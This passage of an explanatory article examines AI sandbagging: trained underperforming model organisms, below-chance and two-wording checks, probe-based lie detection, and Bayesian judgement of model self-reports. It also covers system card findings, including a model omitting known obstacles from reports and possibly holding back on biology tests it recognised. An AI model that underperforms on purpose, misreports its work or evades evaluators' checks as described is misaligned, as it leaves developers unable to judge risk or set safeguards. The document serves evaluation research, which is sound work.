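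Whether training on one test helped with another depended on how widely the model sandbagged. A single science demonstration raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points but had no comparable effect on Oak. A tester worried about one dangerous skill therefore can't count on demonstrations of harmless skills to reveal it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't reveal anything. Refusals fell to almost zero, but the scores mostly got worse.

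### Removing underperformance is easier than proving it

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Removal succeeds if no model is still underperforming at the end, even if honest models also improve. To prove sandbagging, a tester has to rule out innocent explanations for a model's improvement.

Suppose a model's score rises from 40% to 50% after one demonstration. The model may have been sandbagging, or it may have misunderstood what form the answer should take. Say that 80% of sandbaggers and 30% of honest models would gain this much, and that the tester initially thought there was a 5% chance of sandbagging. The gain raises that chance to only 12%:

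0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.12

A developer who adds safeguards at 45% doesn't need to settle the question, because the model has now scored 50%. The training may have added a little skill that the released model won't have, but that would only make the developer more cautious than necessary.

Detection still matters because a model that sandbags may also be deceptive in other ways, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out. A developer who only removes the underperformance wouldn't know to look for that deception.

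Training a model on correct demonstrations to stop it from sandbagging also has practical limits. Outside testers often aren't allowed to train the model, and open-ended work such as research may have no correct demonstrations to use. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to judge the model's own attempts, but a sandbagging model may never produce a good attempt to reinforce.

Some common methods of reinforcement learning compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones. If every attempt fails in the same way, there is nothing to reinforce. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success (1 − 0.99⁸). If the chance is 1 in 100,000, about 0.008% do.

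Jang and colleagues trained model organisms to underperform on biosecurity and AI research tasks. These models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out the ability, while still doing well on related tasks. Fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered the ability. This agrees with the result of the auditing game, but in both studies the researchers had created the underperformance themselves.

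### Scores below chance

Multiple-choice tests allow a check that needs neither training nor access to activations. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3

A score of 10 is about 3.5 standard deviations below that, and guessing would produce a score that low only about once in 7,000 tests. Such a score suggests that the model was avoiding the right answers, as GPT-4o-mini seemed to do in arithmetic after the strongly worded warning.

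Testers have to exclude refusals before drawing this conclusion. A model that refuses 60 of the questions and guesses on the other 40 will also average 10 correct answers. Errors in the answer key can also lower the score, because a model loses a point when it gives the right answer to a mislabelled question. Cooney and colleagues estimate that roughly a third of the questions in WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, may be mislabelled.

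The check doesn't catch a model that imitates a weaker one. If a model could score 80 but imitates one that scores 45, its score is still well above 25 and looks like a weaker model's best effort. The red team trained both of its sandbagging models to imitate weaker models.

A test for below-chance scores can miss even clumsier sandbagging. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) instructed three small models to underperform on questions with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. None scored below chance in any of the four subjects, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, defaulted to its preferred answer letters.

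When Cacioli instead asked for the least likely answer, the two models that had ignored the instruction to underperform scored as low as 2.4%, so they were able to avoid right answers. A score far below chance is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but a score above chance is hardly any evidence that a model is doing its best.

A tester can also look at which letters a model chooses. In the follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Llama-3-8B kept favouring the same letters after the options were rotated and the right answers moved to different letters. It scored 72.1% when the right answer was E and 4.3% when it was A. This pattern appeared in only one small model, and a more capable one could choose its wrong answers by content, without favouring particular letters.

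### The same question in two wordings

Another check, from 2026, uses evaluation awareness. It tests the same biosecurity knowledge with formal questions that resemble an exam and with casual questions that have the loose spelling and punctuation of a chat message. A model that underperforms only when it recognises a test should do worse on the formal questions.

To test the check, its developer instructed GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and a third model to answer wrongly, without saying so, whenever a question looked like part of a laboratory's pre-release testing. Each model answered 200 questions in both wordings, and accuracy differed by more than 50% between them. Without the instruction, the wording made very little difference, so the formal questions weren't simply harder.

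In a further condition, each casual question began with a statement that it was part of an evaluation, and accuracy again fell by at least 50%. So without that statement, the models had not taken most of the casual questions for a test.

These results show that the check can detect sandbagging of this kind, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were instructed to sandbag, so the results aren't evidence that either model does it spontaneously. It was also an easy case, because the instruction tied the wrong answers to exactly the difference that the check measures. The check would probably have missed Cedar, which underperformed by default and would have done badly with both wordings.

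A model that recognises the casual questions as a test would also escape detection. Making the questions convincing was already difficult in 2026. In early trials, models suspected an evaluation whenever a question came with answer options, even if it was casually worded, so the final version uses open-ended questions.

### How realistic the sandbagging models were

The auditing game included only two sandbaggers in its final round, both made from the same base model, and its tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues expect sandbagging to be harder to detect in open-ended work, where it is less obvious what a model's best effort would look like.

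Real sandbaggers could be easier or harder to deal with than Cedar and Oak. The red team had trained these two when and how to underperform. A model without such training would probably have to work this out during testing, and testers might see it doing so in its chain of thought. But it might also resist elicitation in ways that Cedar and Oak didn't, for example by doing well during the elicitation training and then underperforming again on other tasks.

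Taylor and Bloom write in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the sandbagging models probably had no concept of themselves as sandbagging. The models may have learned only to answer like a weaker model. If so, methods that look for signs of deceit would have had little to find.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms whose chains of thought showed that they knew about the behaviour they denied. Two of them underperformed on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. On 94% of new mathematics questions, these two reasoned about underperforming. The researchers then tested whether lie detectors could tell the models' false denials from their honest answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Random guessing would score 0.5.

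| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe similar to the blue team's | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A judge model that read the chains of thought did better on the trained models, at 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden knowledge, which gave the judge an advantage. The probes did badly even though these models showed knowledge of what they were hiding, so a lack of self-understanding in Cedar and Oak probably wasn't the only reason the blue team's probes were unreliable.

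## Judging a capability that cannot be tested before release

The power-grid developer's model denied that it could operate the tool, then failed a test covering two of the attack's ten steps. These results are more reassuring if a model that could operate the tool would rarely have produced them.

### What a single answer is worth

The figures in this example are only illustrative. Suppose that before asking, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model can operate the tool. A capable model would answer "no" 20% of the time, perhaps because it underrates itself, and an incapable one would answer "no" 95% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a model which answered "no" is capable:

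(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.08

The denial lowered the chance from 30% to 8%, a large drop for one question. The table shows what happens when the model recognises the test or tends to be overconfident.

| Answer and situation | How often a capable model gives it | How often an incapable model gives it | Chance that the model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No", test not recognised | 20% | 95% | 8% |
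| "No", capable model recognises the test | 90% | 95% | 29% |
| "Yes", incapable models are overconfident | 80% | 50% | 41% |

If capable models that recognise the test deny the skill 90% of the time, their denials are almost as common as those of incapable models, so the developer learns almost nothing from a denial. Overconfidence similarly weakens a "yes" as evidence. When half of all incapable models claim the skill, a claim raises the probability that a model has it only from 30% to 41%.

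The developer doesn't know whether a capable model would recognise the question as a test. Suppose it will leave out a safeguard only if the chance that the model is capable is below 10%. If there is more than about a 7% chance that a capable model would recognise the test and answer as in the second row, a "no" isn't enough to justify leaving the safeguard out. The developer would therefore have to be nearly sure that the model didn't notice the test before relying on its answer.

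### A denial and a failure with the same cause

The failed partial test looks like a separate piece of evidence. Suppose a capable model would fail it 10% of the time and an incapable one 70% of the time, since the two simulated steps may be among the easier ones. If the denial and the failure are related only through the model's ability, the chance that the model is capable falls to about 1.3%.

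But a model that recognises the test may spoil both results. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a capable model recognises what is going on, and that it then denies the skill 90% of the time and fails the partial test 90% of the time. A capable model now produces both results with a probability of

0.75 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.22

instead of 0.02, and the chance that the model is capable is about 12%. More testing of the same kind makes this worse. If the model also fails a second partial test with the same failure rates, the chance rises to 14%, because an incapable model sometimes passes these tests and a sandbagging one hardly ever does.

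Whether 12% is low enough to leave out the safeguard depends on the harm it would prevent and the burden it would impose. If releasing a capable model without the safeguard would do expected damage 50 times as great as that burden, the safeguard is worth having whenever the chance that the model is capable is above 2%. The developer would therefore leave it out at 1.3%, but clearly shouldn't at 12%. The model's answer and score are the same in both cases, and only the developer's assumption about test recognition differs.

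### GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results

OpenAI faced a version of this problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card it published on 17 November 2026. According to the passages of the card that the blog thezvi quotes, the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Leaving out an obstacle makes the work look more successful than it was. That is a reason to be suspicious when this model claims it can do something, but it is little evidence of whether its denials are true.

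The results in biology were slightly disappointing. thezvi reports that scores fell a little on the tests for OpenAI's High threshold and rose slightly overall on those for the Critical threshold. The model improved elsewhere in science. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports a 9-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests scientific work done through a command line.

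Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger commenting on the published results, thinks the best explanation is that the model detected the evaluation and was less inclined to do well. He calls this effectively sandbagging, whether or not the model chose to do it. He is more worried about sandbagging in general than about these particular scores.

More detail is available from an outside evaluator, which tested several versions of the model before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares it with GPT-6 Astra on six tests:

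| Test | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | up about 3 points, to about 61% |
| The same test, revised to resist shortcuts | up about 3 points, to about 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | up modestly |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | down |
| World-Class Biology | down |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | down from 72.8% to 69.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on three results and lower on three, which is about what one would expect if the two models were equally good at biology. So the puzzle is why it isn't better, rather than why it is worse.

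Chance could explain some of the individual drops. If the screening score were a simple pass rate, distinguishing a 3-point difference from chance would take about 1,700 attempts with each model.

The test set-up can also shift scores by a few points. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2%. SecureBio had obtained the original score with web search on, but the comparison models had been tested without it.

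Refusals can have a much larger effect on scores. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for biology, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI allows it to answer more. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%.

For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for ability that safety training might hide. This raised the model's score on this test from below the indicative 80% threshold for High capability to 85.0%.

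SecureBio excluded refusals from its knowledge scores and compared the two models on the screening test using versions without biological safeguards, so open refusals can't directly explain the lower results. They might still have affected the knowledge scores indirectly, because if GPT-6 Astra had refused more of the difficult questions, its corrected score would be based on an easier set.

The numbers for GPT-Rosalind-6 suggest that this could be a real effect. Dividing the score by the share of questions answered gives about 89% for GPT-6 Astra and 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6, a gap of 3 points between models with identical weights. (The division is rough, because OpenAI scored the most common of 32 answers to each question and the refusal rate may not have been counted the same way.)

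It is also possible that GPT-6.2 Astra didn't learn much more biology. OpenAI's launch post emphasises documents, spreadsheets, coding and lower cost, and a model can improve in those ways without learning more molecular biology.

The remaining explanation is that the model recognized the tests and held back. This is more plausible than it would have been for an older model, because evaluation awareness has increased. The contrast between the model's results on ordinary science and on risk tests also supports it. But the pattern within biology doesn't fit very well. A model hiding dangerous knowledge would presumably start with virology and human pathogens, yet its scores in those areas went up. On the virology test, it scored almost three times the experts' 21.6%.

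Sequitur Research, another outside tester, also found large improvements, according to thezvi. The model could still have recognised only the tests where it did badly and held back on those, but that explanation would fit any set of results, so it needs other evidence. Testers could give a version without safeguards the same questions in formal and casual wording, or train it briefly on correct answers and see whether the weak scores jump.

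OpenAI didn't need to settle this to decide on ordinary safeguards, because it treated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology anyway. The explanation matters more for the Critical threshold, where hidden ability could mean that a model needs stronger safeguards than it has. OpenAI has begun to prepare for models crossing that threshold and is developing four scenarios to inform its threat analysis.

### Arguments that fail separately

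A developer can also rely on several arguments, so that the conclusion still holds if one of them is wrong. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 Risk Report, which divides the case about the danger from its models' own misbehaviour into separate claims. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 has the same structure.

One claim in the sabotage report is about what to expect of the model before seeing its test results. It is based on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing coherently or subtly misaligned models. Another claim is based on the results of the alignment assessment. A further claim is that the model couldn't have undermined that assessment, and both reports discuss evaluation awareness and the realism of the tests in connection with it.

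In the Risk Report's fourth claim, Anthropic argues that its models have limited ability to reason without writing the reasoning down and limited ability in long software tasks. It then considers whether sandbagging could make the models look less capable than they are. This question matters because a low score on long software tasks supports the claim only if the model was trying.

Some of the claims depend on the same evidence. The argument that a model couldn't have undermined the alignment assessment also depends partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. A model that recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them would therefore weaken both this claim and the one about capability. If it also behaved better when it thought someone was watching, the alignment results would be affected too. Only the argument from prior expectations would be unaffected, because it doesn't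 rely on testing the new model.

METR (2026) raised part of this problem in its February review of the Opus 4.6 report. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which made it think there might be more.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. In the March version of the review, METR (2026) adds that it would have been less confident if it hadn't seen weeks of public use without major incidents. So part of its confidence came from evidence that didn't exist when Anthropic released the model.

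Outsiders often can't check such arguments fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this part of the February Risk Report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests of AI research and its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. The monitoring is useful in principle because it doesn't depend on a test the model could recognise. If a model could automate much of a laboratory's research, the laboratory ought to notice its work going faster. METR saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, far more access than a member of the public could get.

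The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

### Testing the parts

The power-grid developer can't run the whole attack, but it can test the skills the attack would need. OpenAI had to do something similar for GPT-6 Astra. One way for a model to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity is to develop working attacks on many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help, using flaws nobody has yet discovered. OpenAI used public and private benchmarks and expert assessments to judge whether Astra could do this.

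Passing a test of a component skill is good evidence that the model has that skill, provided it didn't exploit the test, but weaker evidence that it can carry out the whole attack. If a model succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time, and a single failure ends the attempt, it completes all ten in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes them in about 90%. A model that can notice a failed step and try again might go from 35% to 90% without getting better at any step. A developer who tests the model on a simulated controller that covers two steps therefore learns little about the other eight, or about how the model recovers from mistakes.

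Failure on one component is also hard to interpret. It suggests that the model couldn't carry out the attack alone, but a person with that skill could supply the missing step.

Some component tests also become too easy. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench. A perfect score shows that the model can do everything on the test, but not how much more it can do.

The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) are similarly divided by skill. They include troubleshooting laboratory work, answering questions about protocols and predicting how proteins will function. According to Infobae, OpenAI cautions that the tests measure specific abilities and don't fully examine whether a model could cause biological harm.

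### Harmless stand-ins

Another option is to test the whole job on a harmless target. The developer could build a simulated bottling plant and ask the model to find out how the plant's controllers work, change their settings and keep the line running. This involves many of the same steps as the attack on the grid, including the later ones.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a proxy test by Sequitur Research. In a simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms that stood in for dangerous ones, then design a two-stage check of its own results. OpenAI had also planned studies with people. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) mentions laboratory studies of how well novices do on harmless proxy tasks.

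A model has less reason to hold back on a stand-in task, and is less likely to refuse it, if it doesn't connect the task with danger. But it is hard to know how much of the model's success would carry over to the real task. Real grid controllers may have defences that the bottling plant lacks, and a simulated laboratory has no contaminated samples or broken equipment unless someone programs them in. The developer can check how well results carry over by using skills it can test both ways. If earlier models' scores on the bottling plant closely matched their scores on a sealed copy of some real system, the stand-in deserves more weight.

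Ordinary scientific work can serve the same purpose even if nobody designed it as a safety test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory experiments in which proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five different targets. Specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the results don't measure GPT-6.2 alone, but they do show that its work can hold up outside a simulation. If a model like this denied knowing anything about protein design, such results would give evaluators good reason to doubt it.

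New material also keeps a model from relying on remembered answers. Turner describes Bio-Probe, in which OpenAI gives a model unpublished experiments from seven academics and asks how likely each one is to support a hypothesis. But it uses only 21 experimental results. If each counted as one right-or-wrong question, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, too large to detect a modest improvement from one model to another.

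### Training the model before the test

The developer can also try to remove any underperformance before running the partial test. In the auditing exercise, training on a single correct demonstration was often enough. For the grid tool, the developer would need correct solutions to the simulated steps, or to similar steps on a harmless controller.

Suppose the model has denied the skill and failed the partial test, leaving a 12% chance that it is capable. The developer trains it on a few demonstrations and it fails again. If this training cuts a sandbagging model's failure rate from 90% to 20%, and an incapable model's only from 70% to 65%, the chance drops to about 4%. If it cuts the sandbagging model's failure rate only to 50%, the chance is still about 9%. The second failure is therefore more reassuring the better the training works against sandbagging, which the developer has to establish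 on other models. Under the 2% rule from earlier, the developer would keep the safeguard in either case.

A pass after training would be reason enough to keep the safeguard, especially if users will be able to train the model themselves.

Testers can also avoid refusals by asking for a version without safeguards, as SecureBio did, but a version with only some safeguards removed can be easy to misread. On the screening test, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its external biology filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests. In some cases it quietly replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. A grader that looked only for refusals would have missed this, and one that checked only the final sequence might have mistaken it for incompetence. SecureBio points out that the help could still apply to a harmful sequence. OpenAI then supplied an updated version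 that refused every request.

### Releasing to a few users and watching

If no test can settle the question, the developer might give the model to a small group and see what happens. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved organisations. According to Infobae, each organisation must show a legitimate purpose and control who can use the model, and a qualified person must review its output before it informs experiments or important decisions.

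Real use avoids some of the problems of testing because the tasks are genuine and don't have to be made to look that way. It can also reveal abilities that no tester thought to look for. Under favourable assumptions, a lack of observed successful misuse puts an upper limit on the success rate. If monitoring detects no successes in n independent misuse attempts, that limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 0.3% after 1,000 attempts.

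But n counts attempts at the dangerous task, not conversations. A million conversations in which approved scientists ask about drug development provide almost no evidence about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Restricting access makes the release safer, but it also excludes most of the people who would have attempted the task. If the monitor detects only half of the successes, the limit doubles to about 0.6%.

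OpenAI acknowledges several of these limits in its post on measuring alignment, though that post is about misbehaviour rather than capability. Rare failures may take a long time to show up, monitors can miss them, and safeguards that block an action also prevent anyone from seeing what the model would have done next.

Monitoring can also fail for mundane reasons. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons didn't run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A developer that cited a lack of incidents during this time would first have to show that its filters were running on the relevant traffic.

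Observing a model after release is most useful for deciding whether to widen access after a cautious start. It can't justify leaving out safeguards at the beginning, because the harm may happen before the evidence appears. OpenAI took this position in 2025, when it wrote that it wasn't acceptable to wait for an actual biological threat before deciding on safeguards.

### When asking the model still helps

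A self-report can help the developer decide what to test, since following up a false lead takes only some time. Suppose the developer has a list of 20 dangerous skills, the model has six of them, and there is time to test five. If the developer picks at random, it will find 1.5 of them on average. If it picks from the skills the model claims to have, it will find about two, assuming the rates in the third row of the first table. The improvement is modest, but asking the model takes almost no effort.

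The details of a model's claim can be more useful than the claim itself, because the developer can test them. If the model reports that it could operate the grid tool and explains how it would get past a controller's password check, the developer can try that step in the simulator instead of trusting the model's estimate of its own ability.

A model's denial that it has a capability is most informative when other evidence contradicts it. If a model says it can't work with industrial controllers and then runs a bottling plant without difficulty, the developer learns that the model is either mistaken about its abilities or misreporting them. The developer can investigate which by asking again under different framings. In the meantime, it should give little weight to the model's denials about skills that nobody can test.
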